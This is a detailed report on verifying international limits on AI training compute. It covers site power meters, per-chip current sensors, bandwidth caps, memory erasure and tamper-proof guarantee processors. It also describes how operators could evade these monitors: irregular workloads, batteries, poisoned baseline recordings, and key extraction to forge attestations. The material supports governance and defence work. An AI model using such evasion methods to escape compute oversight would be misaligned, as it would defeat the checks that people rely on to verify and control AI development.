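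They estimate that this would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters, mostly to make the arithmetic exactly repeatable, and that a working prototype is about three years away. This excludes the cost of making the proofs, and nobody has measured the complete system. They list 13 open problems. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, runs across several data centres, or models that use only some of their parameters for each token, such as DeepSeek-V3 and many other leading models. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* therefore relies for now on repeating samples in sealed rooms, and keeps zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative to adopt if they mature.

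## How to detect undeclared training in a known data centre

Repeating parts of a declared training run doesn't help a verifier check chips whose owner says they aren't used for training. Suppose a company declares that it uses the 100,000 chips at one of its sites only to answer customers' questions. The verifier has to establish that no undeclared work happens at a known site (claim 2.A), preferably without reading the customers' conversations or the model's weights. It can use network taps and recomputation, or measure physical side effects of the work, such as electricity use.

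### How training and inference differ

Training on many chips repeats a regular cycle. The chips first calculate gradients, which show how to adjust the weights, and draw close to full power. They then exchange and combine the gradients, using less power while they wait for the slowest chip. Because they all wait, the power use of thousands of chips rises and falls together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models a large run as repeating this cycle 0.5 to 1.5 times a second, with power falling by about 30 percent of the peak during the exchange.

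Inference also proceeds in steps, but customers' requests keep joining and leaving the queue, so the amount of work per step varies and power draw has no steady rhythm. Separate copies of a model aren't synchronised either. If 100 copies fluctuate independently, their peaks and dips partly cancel, and the total fluctuates only about 10 times as much as one copy. In a training run, 100 synchronised groups of chips fluctuate 100 times as much as one group.

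The traffic between chips differs even more. A full set of gradients for a model with 70 billion parameters is 140 gigabytes in 16-bit precision, and ordinary training combines a new set at every step. A copy of the model that answers questions receives and sends text, at a few bytes per token.

Training also takes more memory than serving. With a common training method, the weights, gradients and running averages take about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.1 terabytes for this model, compared with 140 gigabytes for the finished weights. But serving software uses spare memory to store intermediate results from each conversation, so a verifier can't detect training just by looking for full memory. The effect of erasing memory is a more useful difference. An operator who only serves customers can erase a chip's memory and reload the same approved model with little harm, while a training run would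 lose everything it had learned since it last saved its weights elsewhere.

### A power meter for the whole site

Kimpson, Baker and Graham asked whether a verifier could recognise the training cycle using a single power meter on a data centre's electricity supply. The verifier would own the meter and protect it against tampering, and the operator would control everything behind it. The meter can be clamped onto a cable at an existing site, and the method doesn't require anyone to trust the chips.

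The researchers had no recordings from a real site with many chips, so they simulated one. In the simulation, one large job uses 90 percent of the power that goes to AI work, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The detector has to tell whether the large job is training or inference.

The training cycle shows up as extra power variation at one frequency, around one cycle a second. This frequency drifts because an overheating chip or a congested cable can slow the whole run for seconds or hours. To follow the drifting signal, Kimpson and colleagues used Viterbi tracking, a method from sonar and gravitational-wave searches.

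The program cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each. For each frame, it measures how strongly the power varies at each of 23 frequencies between about 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. The contrast of a frequency is the natural logarithm of its strength divided by the median strength in that frame. The program then looks for the path through the frames, with one frequency in each, that has the highest score:

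score = (total contrast along the path − number of frequency steps the path moves) ÷ number of frames

A path loses one point each time it moves to a neighbouring frequency, so it can follow a strong signal that drifts slowly but gains little by jumping between random peaks. The program reports training when the score is above about 0.91, a threshold that inference exceeds in 1 percent of simulated five-minute periods. In one example, inference scored 0.73.

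At this threshold, the tracker detected all 200 simulated training runs when the cycle drifted little or moderately, and 96 percent at the greatest drift tested. A simpler test for a peak at one fixed frequency detected 98 percent of runs with no drift, but only 23 percent at a level of drift where the tracker detected every run.

#### When the signal disappears

The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. If it averages over a full second, the high and low parts of a one-second cycle cancel, and the signal weakens about a hundredfold. An ordinary billing meter, which adds up energy over many minutes, would miss the signal.

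An operator can also try to hide the cycle. Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight general strategies for doing this, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the tracker. The strongest form of this variation hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods. Over a whole day, the verifier still caught at least 87 percent of such runs, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. A second day would reduce the share that escapes from 13 percent to below 2 percent if the two days' results were independent, but a disguise that works one day may well work the next.

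In small training experiments, hiding this way also required 93 to 267 percent more compute to get an equally good model. With that much extra compute, a run that would normally take 24 days takes 46 to 88 days, which gives the verifier more time to find it.

Large batteries between the chips and the meter are a more serious problem, because they could smooth the load until the meter recorded no cycle. The study did not model this case. It also excluded training that does not run in synchronised steps, and training whose cycle falls outside the range the tracker searches. Other machinery with a similar power cycle can cause false alarms.

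A site meter may miss training runs large enough to exceed a low cap. The simulated site always contains four small training runs, each using 1.25 percent of the AI power, and the detector treats these as normal background. At a site with 100,000 chips, each run would use 1,250 chips. At the rate used in earlier examples, those chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit, in about 23 days. A site meter therefore suits a rule against very large runs, but the verifier needs sensors closer to the chips to enforce a low cap.

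### A current sensor on one chip

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested such a sensor on an Nvidia H200 chip. The sensor was a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable and detects changes in the current. It took about 200,000 readings a second for a total of 23.4 hours while the chip ran various kinds of work.

Most earlier studies used labelled examples to teach a program to tell training from inference, but such a program may fail on work unlike its examples. Kimpson tried two published detectors of this kind, by Gargiulo and Kulp, on the new recordings. One caught all three runs in which training was hidden alongside inference, but it also classified every sample of prompt-reading, an ordinary part of inference, as training. The other rarely made that mistake but completely missed the hardest of the three runs.

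Kimpson's own detector learns only what permitted work looks like and flags anything else. The operator declares three activities: reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. The verifier records the current during each one and divides the recording into five-second windows. For each window, a program calculates 25 features of how the current varies, leaving out its overall strength. It then repeatedly splits the windows into groups at random. A window that ends up alone after only a few splits gets a high anomaly score.

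The threshold is set so that 95 percent of the windows in a second recording of permitted work score below it. To avoid reacting to a single odd window, the monitor raises an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold. During monitoring, a new window starts every second, so an alarm can follow within a few seconds.

The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows that contained training, including training hidden in five ways, among them alternating it with inference, running the two side by side and making the timing irregular. On a separate test day, Kimpson inserted episodes of training lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes into declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 that counted, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began, so those detections are weaker evidence.

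The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, including when the alarm occurred, and generated answers for less than half an hour. With so little data on ordinary use, Kimpson could only put an upper limit of about 6.3 an hour on false alarms while the chip was generating answers.

The experiment used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a leading model. The hidden training did not adapt to the detector, and Kimpson did not test the disguise that had worked best against earlier detectors. The hidden run that was hardest to detect scored as low as 0.658, only slightly above the threshold of 0.629, and a few windows of permitted work scored higher than 0.658.

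An alarm from this monitor shows only that the chip did something undeclared. When the chip did busy work unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time. An agreement would therefore have to require operators to declare every kind of work, which is easy for a chip that runs one model and much harder for a cloud company with thousands of customers. Kimpson compares an alarm to an "anomaly" in nuclear inspections, which starts an inquiry and may have an innocent explanation.

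#### Why a corrupted recording fails silently

The monitor depends on a truthful recording of permitted work, but the operator controls the chip while the verifier makes that recording. Kimpson tested what happens when the recording is wrong.

If the verifier forgets to record an activity, the mistake is obvious. When the recordings covered only answer generation, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip sat idle. Someone would investigate and add the missing activity to the recordings.

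If the operator secretly trains during the recording, the monitor can miss similar training later. Once training makes up about 5 percent of the second recording, the threshold rises to the level of the training scores, and similar training no longer exceeds it. Permitted work scores even lower, so it also causes fewer alarms. Training in the first recording has a similar effect, because the program learns to treat training as normal. In both cases the monitor raises few alarms, and the verifier has no reason to suspect that it is failing.

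An honest mistake can have the same effect. When Kimpson left the idle chip out of the first recording but included it in the second, the threshold rose to 0.786. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work.

A verifier can test for this by running known training on the chip and checking whether the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged all of it, and the one with the 0.786 threshold flagged 0.17 percent. But the test has to resemble what a cheat would do, because with 5 percent training in the second recording, the monitor still flagged almost all ordinary training while missing the hardest hidden run.

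Inspectors therefore need to control the chip's software while they record, and they should record on several days. When Kimpson used short recordings from one day, the monitor flagged 29 percent of the same permitted work on other days.

### False alarms at a large site

One false alarm in 8.8 hours would be too many for a verifier monitoring a whole site. If each of 100,000 chips behaved like Kimpson's, independently of the others, each would cause 2.7 false alarms a day, and the site would have about 270,000. This only illustrates the scale, because one alarm is far too little evidence for a reliable rate. At the upper limit for answer generation, the same calculation gives 15 million a day.

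No inspectorate could investigate each of these alarms, so the verifier has to combine alarms across chips. If a false alarm lasts 10 seconds, about 32 of the 100,000 chips will be giving one at any moment. The number will vary by chance but would almost never reach 100. The verifier could therefore ignore fewer than 100 simultaneous alarms and still notice a run on 1,000 chips within seconds. A run on fewer than 100 chips could go undetected, but at the rate used earlier it would need more than 290 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

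The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that chips raise false alarms independently. A software update, a new model or a hot afternoon could change the current in thousands of chips at once, and they might all raise an alarm together. The verifier would need to know about such events in advance and make new recordings after each major change in the declared work.

The verifier can also look at how long alarms last. A chip with 2.7 false alarms a day, each lasting 10 seconds, spends 27 seconds a day in alarm, whereas a chip that trains all day should be in alarm nearly all day. This makes it practical to monitor only a sample of the chips. If 1,000 of the 100,000 chips are training, 500 randomly placed sensors have a 99 percent chance of covering at least one of them. The operator must not know which chips have sensors, so every chip would need an identical sensor housing, and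 most housings would be empty.

Sampling also reduces the amount of data. At two bytes per reading, one sensor produces about 35 gigabytes a day, and 100,000 would produce 3.5 petabytes. Each sensor would probably have to calculate the features itself and discard the raw readings.

Site meters would produce fewer false alarms in total, because each site has only one meter. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per meter per day, the estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts would together produce between one false alarm every three days and about one a day. Inspectors could follow up that many if real sites behave like the simulated ones.

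### Limiting the traffic between groups of chips

Sensors detect training after it starts, but a verifier can also make large training runs impractical by limiting how fast groups of chips exchange data. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* examines this option. The natural group is a rack, a cabinet that holds the equivalent of about 100 H100s. Fast cables between racks carry around 400 gigabytes a second. Inspectors could have these cables removed, leaving only slower connections, or fit simple devices that enforce a much lower limit.

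The effect on ordinary training of the 70-billion-parameter model would be drastic. The times below cover only exchanging uncompressed gradients, and a real run needs at least thousands of steps.

| Speed of the link | One exchange of 140 gigabytes | 1,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 400 gigabytes a second | 0.35 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 100 megabytes a second | 23 minutes | 16 days |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 16 days | 44 years |

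Text inference can work within the lowest limit because text is compact. Google processed 480 trillion tokens a month with roughly 3 million H100-equivalents, an average of about 6,200 tokens, or 20 kilobytes, a second for each rack. Racks that serve customers must average more, since some of Google's chips do other work, but a limit of 100 kilobytes a second allows for that. Video would exceed this limit, so a company that generates it would need an exception, and its racks would need closer monitoring. A model also has to fit within one rack, or its internal traffic would hit the limit.

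Bandwidth limits reveal no secrets, and an inspector can see whether a cable is missing. The main objection is that reinforcement learning consists largely of inference and needs much less communication than other training, so bandwidth limits alone might hardly slow it. The limits also work only because today's training methods exchange so much data, and researchers may find methods that exchange less.

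*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* therefore argues for adding at least one stronger measure. The first is to account for more than 95 percent of the site's computation. As with declared training, the verifier can repeat a sample of the work to estimate how much chip time the work should have taken, and compare this with the site's capacity. The method works best at a busy site. If customers use only 60 percent of the capacity at night, the verifier has to confirm that the other chips are idle, and a power or current sensor could help with this.

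Even accounting for 95 percent of the chips at a site with 100,000 leaves 5,000 unexplained, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days. The 95 percent figure assumes that a state might be able to hide about 5 percent of its chips elsewhere anyway, so it would gain little from hiding a smaller share at a known site. This reasoning makes sense for a cap near the frontier but not for one as low as the MIRI draft's.

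Another option is to erase the chips' memory every few minutes. The verifier sends a short starting number, from which the chips generate enough random-looking data to fill their memory. The verifier then requests randomly chosen pieces of that data. Generating the data takes time, so a chip can return the pieces quickly only if it has stored the data, which overwrites whatever was in its memory. Afterwards the operator reloads the approved model. The erasure has to be nearly complete, because a hidden model of one gigabyte would take up only 0.005 percent of the memory in a rack of 100 recent chips, which is about 19 terabytes.

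The remaining option is to make recomputation so exact that less than 0.01 percent of the outgoing traffic could carry anything undeclared. With the prototypes available at the time of writing, about 1 percent could. The analysis originally concluded that nobody had shown that any of the three measures could work at short notice. According to a later note, working prototypes of some of them are expected within months.

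### Whether to allow only inference at first

All these methods are simplest to use when all training at the site is banned. If some training is legal, the power signal no longer separates permitted work from forbidden work, and the operator needs the fast cables back. Negotiators must therefore decide whether to start by halting all training at monitored sites. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) defines inference-only verification as showing that monitored chips only run permitted models. Training verification instead checks that training stays within agreed limits.

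The verification plan in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* puts inference-only verification first and verified training second. In that scenario, the United States and China reach their deal in 2029, only just in time. According to *Introducing Plan A*, they bring all old and new chips into secure data centres that both sides audit.

When time is short, there is a good case for checking inference before training. To check inference, the verifier needs a list of approved models and a way to confirm that a sample of answers came from them. Each answer depends on a fixed set of weights and a fairly short input, so repeating it takes little compute. Checking training also requires the verifier to examine more of the company's secrets, such as its data and code, and decide whether the method is allowed. Customers can keep using existing models in the meantime, so halting training is less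 disruptive than switching off the chips.

Lui warns against staking most of the technical and political effort on inference-only verification, but does not call the approach useless or want everyone to turn to training verification. Lui accepts that training verification is arguably harder, but it would let some training continue under an agreement.

That advantage grows with time. A halt of a few months would do little more than delay developers, but during a halt of several years they could not retrain a model to fix a dangerous flaw, teach it about recent events or build a specialised medical model. Pressure to resume would grow, and if nobody had developed ways to check training, governments would have to choose between prolonging the halt and allowing training they could not verify.

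An inference-only rule would not prevent a software overhang either, because a company could use its approved models to search for better training methods through inference alone. Lifland points out that a rule on internal use of AI would require auditors to separate internal from external work, and to check that models released to customers are not doing AI research whose results return to the company. Auditors cannot make that distinction with bandwidth limits and power meters, because the physical work is the same.

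Plan A and Lui disagree more about how much work should go into training verification now than about which check should come first. Starting with inference seems right if an agreement has to take effect quickly. The case for funding training verification in parallel is also strong, because it will take longer to develop and a lasting agreement will probably need it.

#### How ready the methods are

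Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* says verification is possible but will develop in steps. Amodo is a hardware engineering firm that hosted the chip and sensor for Kimpson's experiment, so it knows the equipment well but has an interest in the field's growth. It is building a pilot system that combines network taps and recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200s, and has separate projects on power analysis and memory erasure. Amodo also describes a test site, run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification mechanisms. The team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes.

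A site with 100,000 chips is far larger than one rack. *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey by David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes that the tools aren't ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to reopen. David recommends Tom Milton's October interview with 80,000 Hours as a better introduction than the survey.

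AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that an agreement doesn't have to wait for new technology. It proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside the leading companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip activity. With this access, inspectors could learn the purpose of a job, which no current sensor can detect.

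Inspection puts secrets at risk, because inspectors can remember a rival's training methods even if they copy nothing. The company also operates the systems that produce the records, so a state willing to falsify the records could mislead inspectors unless they had independent measurements. A power meter would still be useful under this plan, because it would give inspectors one source of evidence that the company does not control.

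## How chips could report or restrict their own use

An electrical current sensor can show that a chip is doing something undeclared, but not what it is doing. A small processor sealed in beside the chip could examine the instructions and data directly and pass on only a conclusion. These designs are called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. David "davidad" Dalrymple came up with the original concept and developed it with James Petrie, Onni Aarne and Nora Ammann in an interim report in August 2024. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, commissioned three fuller reports, which appeared in April 2025.

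In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue that an inspector could examine both sides' AI work and report only whether each had complied, but that rival states would struggle to find an inspector they all trusted. They suggest that hardware whose design everyone can examine might do this job instead.

### The parts of the device

The main design in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) puts each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a guarantee processor. All instructions and data going in or out pass through this processor, so the verifier has less need to trust the AI chip or understand its internal design, which its maker usually keeps secret.

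The guarantee processor holds a private key, a secret number that it uses to sign statements. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that a statement came from that processor and that nobody has altered it. The processor also encrypts the data it sends, so only approved devices can read it.

Someone who extracted a private key could sign false statements on any computer, so the enclosure has to protect the key. One option is a fine mesh of conductors in the enclosure's walls. Cutting or drilling through the mesh changes its electrical properties, and a separate circuit then erases the key. A battery keeps the circuit working when the power is off. A device without its key can no longer sign anything, so a verifier who expects regular signed messages will notice the break-in. The circuit could also disable the AI chip permanently, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses.

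The guarantee processor could count the AI chip's operations by reading the chip's own performance counters, analysing the instructions sent to the chip or estimating the work from the chip's power use. It could also repeat a small random part of each calculation and compare the results. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, have 192 main processing units, so checking the work of one unit would take about 1/192 of the chip's computing power.

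Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would accept an extra cost of 1 to 2 percent in ordinary circumstances, 5 percent to satisfy regulations, and 20 percent if the project had high-level political support.

### One claim, from the chips to the verifier

Suppose a company has to show that it trained a model with less than 10²⁴ FLOP. As in the earlier example, it uses 1,000 H100s and 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The devices would establish the claim as follows:

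1. Each device restarts to clear its memory, generates a random session number and sets its count to zero.
2. The guarantee processor counts the AI chip's operations. By the end of the run, each device has counted about 8.4 × 10²⁰.
3. When a device sends data to another, it attaches a log of all the session numbers it has received, with the latest count for each. The receiving device adds any new entries to its own log. If it already has an entry, it keeps the higher count.
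4. When the finished weights leave the cluster, a guarantee processor adds up the 1,000 entries and compares the total with 10²⁴. It then signs a certificate that the model took less than 10²⁴ FLOP.

The verifier checks the signature and learns nothing about the exact total, the data or the model's design.

The log lists devices separately to avoid counting the same work twice. Suppose one device does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the log kept only a single running total, the first device would add the 3,000 it received to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. Separate entries give the correct total of 3,000. A log covering a million devices takes up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes of data the devices routinely send each other.

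Encryption keeps outsiders from reading or altering this traffic. Each guarantee processor generates a temporary key and sends it, encrypted, only to the devices meant to receive its data. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting an H100's connection to the wider network would take the equivalent of about 0.5 percent of its computing power. Encrypting the much faster links between neighbouring chips would take 3 percent, and encrypting all traffic to memory would take 11 percent. Dedicated encryption hardware might reduce this overhead.

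#### What the count can miss

A company could try to reset the count by exporting a half-trained model, disguising it as training data and feeding it into a new run. To prevent this, the guarantee processors would hash all incoming data. An auditor could inspect the data and confirm where it came from, or the rules could require proof that the data had existed for some time. Petrie and Aarne estimate that, with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run and a three-month wait, a company would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP by chaining runs together. Customers' questions have to be processed without that wait, so the system would admit small amounts of unexplained data and keep a running total.

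The count can also miss discarded work. If a device generates failed answers during reinforcement learning and sends nothing to the other devices, their logs will omit its operations. An agreement that counts all the compute used to generate training examples would need an extra rule for such devices.

### From reporting to restricting

If a guarantee processor only reports, the company can still break the rule, but it cannot then get a valid certificate. The enclosure only has to show when someone has tampered with it. If the processor is meant to prevent violations, the enclosure has to disable the chip before anyone can bypass the processor. Evidence of tampering would not stop a state that no longer cares about being caught from opening the enclosures and using the chips freely.

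One way to restrict chips is to require an operating licence, a signed permission with an expiry date. Without it, the guarantee processor blocks certain work, such as training above a given amount of compute. Small users could do without a licence if their devices limited cluster size. The guarantee processors already control which devices can read each other's data, so they could refuse to connect more than, say, 16 chips, the number the MIRI draft allows outside declared facilities.

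Petrie and colleagues also suggest that every device should have to install new firmware regularly, for example every three months, or stop working. Firmware is the basic software that controls a piece of hardware. The updates would fix security flaws and bring in new rules. The parties could change the interval between them.

Whoever signs the firmware controls the rules. To keep one state from controlling them alone, a device could accept an update only if at least *k* of *n* named parties had signed it. If five states held signing keys and *k* was four, no single state could impose or block a change. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more signatures for a change to the whole system than for adjusting a number within an agreed range. An update could also change who signs future updates, so the parties would probably want to make this especially difficult.

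Expiring firmware makes a veto much more powerful. If every update needs both American and Chinese signatures and one side refuses to sign, all the chips stop when the current firmware expires. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider extending the life of the old firmware during a disagreement and falling back on a basic set of rules. Negotiators would have to choose those rules carefully, because a state that preferred them to the current ones could get them by refusing to sign.

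Even a system that enforces its own rules cannot permanently bind a state that makes chips, because the state can start producing ordinary ones again. The devices also cannot detect what someone intends to do with a result. A search for security holes in a computer system looks the same whether the user plans to fix them or exploit them.

### Back doors, remote shutdown and concentrated power

A state has good reason to worry about a rival's processor inside its most valuable computers. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. Aarne and Petrie cite an older suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.

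The first defence is to publish the design of the guarantee processor and its software for anyone to examine. This is feasible because the processor can be much simpler than an AI chip and doesn't need to contain the manufacturer's trade secrets. Experts can still miss a subtle weakness, particularly in the enclosure, because physical security is a less established science than cryptography. Aarne and Petrie therefore want specialists from rival states to design the enclosure together and justify each choice to one another.

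If states cannot work together, two rival blocs could each make a guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. Enclosures made by different blocs could also be nested. A back door in one bloc's part would then be of little use unless the other bloc's part had a matching one. Duplication might raise the extra cost from 5 to 10 percent, which Aarne and Petrie don't consider prohibitive.

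Alternatively, each bloc could make the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give each a motive to make them hard to open. This wouldn't work for guarantee processors, because a bloc could hide a flaw in the licence system and use it to restrict the other side's chips.

#### Checking that the devices match the design

A sound design doesn't protect against someone altering the devices during manufacture. Aarne and Petrie suggest stationing inspectors permanently at the plants and testing about one in 1,000 finished devices in detail, including scanning the chip to compare it with the published design. Customers would receive a random selection of devices, so someone trying to cheat could not arrange to buy a compromised batch.

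As with counting chips, a sample of this size would probably catch a cheat who had compromised 1,000 devices, so it gives useful protection against secret training. It gives almost no protection against model theft because, as Aarne and Petrie note, a thief might need to compromise only one device to extract the weights, and the chance of sampling that device is 0.1 percent.

#### Who can switch the chips off

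Petrie and colleagues' design separates the circuit that responds to tampering from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger the circuit remotely. But the signers can still shut chips down remotely, though more slowly, because licences and firmware expire.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of such mechanisms, objects that a single guarantee processor, though easier to protect than many scattered parts, is also a single point of failure. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) instead proposes spreading thousands of independent security blocks across each new chip. Several parties might have to authorise the chip's use. Spreading out the blocks should make the off-switch harder to remove, but that may make it more alarming to a state that fears remote shutdown.

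Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system for controlling compute could be badly abused. One safeguard is to require several major states to approve every rule, which should limit the rules to matters of shared concern. This would give less protection to a country that depends on AI chips but has no key for signing the rules.

The other safeguard is to use the devices only for verification. They would give states no new power to coerce, though nothing in the hardware would prevent a violation. This seems the better choice for a first agreement between rivals, because neither side would have to accept a switch that the other could misuse, and the enclosure would only need to reveal tampering. The case for restrictions is stronger if a violation could do irreversible harm before anyone could respond.

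### What current chips can do

Confidential computing already provides some of the functions of a guarantee processor. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key. When the chip starts, it hashes the software it is loading and signs the result, producing an attestation. A remote user compares the hash with that of the approved software and checks the signature against the manufacturer's records before sending any secrets. While the chip processes the data, encryption and isolation keep the machine's operator from reading it.

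Petrie and Aarne describe how two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, use the security keys in ordinary processors and AI chips to sign a record of the code and data used in training. An auditor can check the record, but the developer can also run other software that makes no record. This kind of attestation can therefore support a claim about one declared run, but it cannot by itself show that there were no others.

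Scale is another problem. In April 2025, Nvidia's early version worked only within a single server. In May 2026, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, still described implementations as typically unsuitable for large-scale training or for running the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. The user also has to trust the company that designed the chip and manages its keys, so a Chinese verifier examining an Nvidia chip would have to trust an American company.

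#### Physical attacks since 2025

Confidential computing mainly protects a cloud company's customers against hackers and curious staff. Under an agreement between states, it would have to withstand an operator who owns the building and can open the servers without time pressure. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that current protections were not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries.

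Much less capable adversaries have already broken them. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they recorded traffic between a server's main processor and its memory, and recovered keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations. With such a key, they could also make an Nvidia AI chip appear to be running in its protected mode when it was not. At about the same time, a team that included researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium showed that a device costing around $50 could get past the memory protection of some Intel and AMD processors.

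Intel and AMD do not claim that these features resist someone with physical access to the hardware. That may be acceptable to ordinary customers, but under a treaty, an attestation from a server that the inspected party holds is weak evidence unless something else, such as a seal, a camera or an inspector, shows that nobody has opened the machine.

#### Enclosures and prototypes

Stronger enclosures exist for small devices. Banks and governments keep cryptographic keys in sealed modules, and in April 2025 four products had the highest rating under the main US security standard, FIPS 140. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, though someone had broken an older IBM module. Petrie and Aarne still think attackers with a state's resources could probably get into the best current enclosures. They don't know how much that would cost per device, which matters because a cheat training a large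 model would have to open thousands.

AI chips are also harder to enclose because each can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and the air or liquid that removes it has to pass through the enclosure's walls or exchange heat with them. Enclosing a whole rack avoids fitting walls tightly around each chip, but a single break-in exposes many chips. With more chips inside, a chip failure is also more likely, and repairing it means opening the enclosure. To avoid opening it, builders could include spare chips and leave the failed ones in place.

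By April 2025, one flexHEG prototype existed, which monitored a chip by measuring its power use in detail. In May 2026, Amodo, Lucid Computing and the research organisation RAND were hiring people to build prototype verification systems, and the workshop's organisers were offering small research grants. According to the workshop account, many of the approaches discussed there are not yet ready to deploy at scale. Petrie and Aarne had wanted flexHEG devices ready for large-scale use by 2027.

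### Retrofitting servers or waiting for new chips

States could add these functions to equipment already in use or require them in new chips. Petrie and Aarne compare four approaches.

| Approach | Time needed | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that uses existing attestation | Shortest | Needs no new hardware | The operator can run other software, and physical attacks can produce false attestations |
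| New firmware for existing chips | Short, with the chipmaker's help | Can require a licence before the chip will run | Outsiders cannot easily check it, and physical attacks may bypass it |
| Guarantee processor and enclosure added to existing servers | Longer, but less than for new chips | Other companies can build it for several types of chip | Easier to separate from the AI chip |
| Guarantee processor built into new chips | 3.7 to 7.9 years | Hardest to tamper with | Older chips do not have it |

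Manufacturers might take one to four years to change all the leading chip designs, and older chips would then take an estimated 2.7 to 3.9 years to become too outdated for frontier training. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the new chips would take over between late 2030 and late 2034. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of proposed requirements for protecting AI systems from the most capable states, explains part of the delay. Features such as attestation and tamper protection have to be in a chip's design before the manufacturer finalises it, so buyers cannot have them added once the chip is on sale.

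Even 2034 could be too early if the agreement has a low cap. The estimate assumes that old chips stop mattering once they are no longer useful for frontier models, but 1,000 H100s could still reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. The parties would have to retrofit the old chips, monitor them in other ways or destroy them.

Petrie and Aarne consider the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster, the most promising option for retrofitting. All traffic between servers already passes through it, and many cards can encrypt that traffic. A company can also replace the card without redesigning the AI chip, and Amazon already makes its own. The card can monitor less than a processor built into the chip could, because traffic between chips inside the same server doesn't pass through it. An enclosure around the whole server would make it harder for an operator to exploit this gap or bypass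 the card.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends existing counters for near-term domestic rules, where companies cooperate, and enclosed guarantee processors for international agreements that need more assurance. An international agreement that has to start within the next few years could therefore use neither with much confidence. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that relies on network taps and repeated calculations, needs no chip that both sides trust, and never uses seals or hardware keys as the only defence against tampering. This system seems the safer foundation for an early agreement, with attestation as an additional check.

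### US rules on chip security

The United States is close to requiring some security measures for exported AI chips, as part of export controls rather than an agreement with China. On 8 December 2026, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which the House could vote on within days, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). The bill's three measures on chips include the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking machines.

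The third, the Chip Security Act, is the most directly relevant to verification. It would make the Commerce Department write rules requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. A House committee's version from March 2026 gave the department up to a year to write them. It defined a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include regular visits by auditors, so the department could satisfy the law without any change to the chips. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the text calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be random or at short notice. A company that knows when auditors are coming can move equipment beforehand.

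In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him the company could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

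On 30 November, Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can help show where chips are. Nvidia gave no start date. The software covers 100,000 chips, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which also cites an estimate from the research centre CSET that such methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best.

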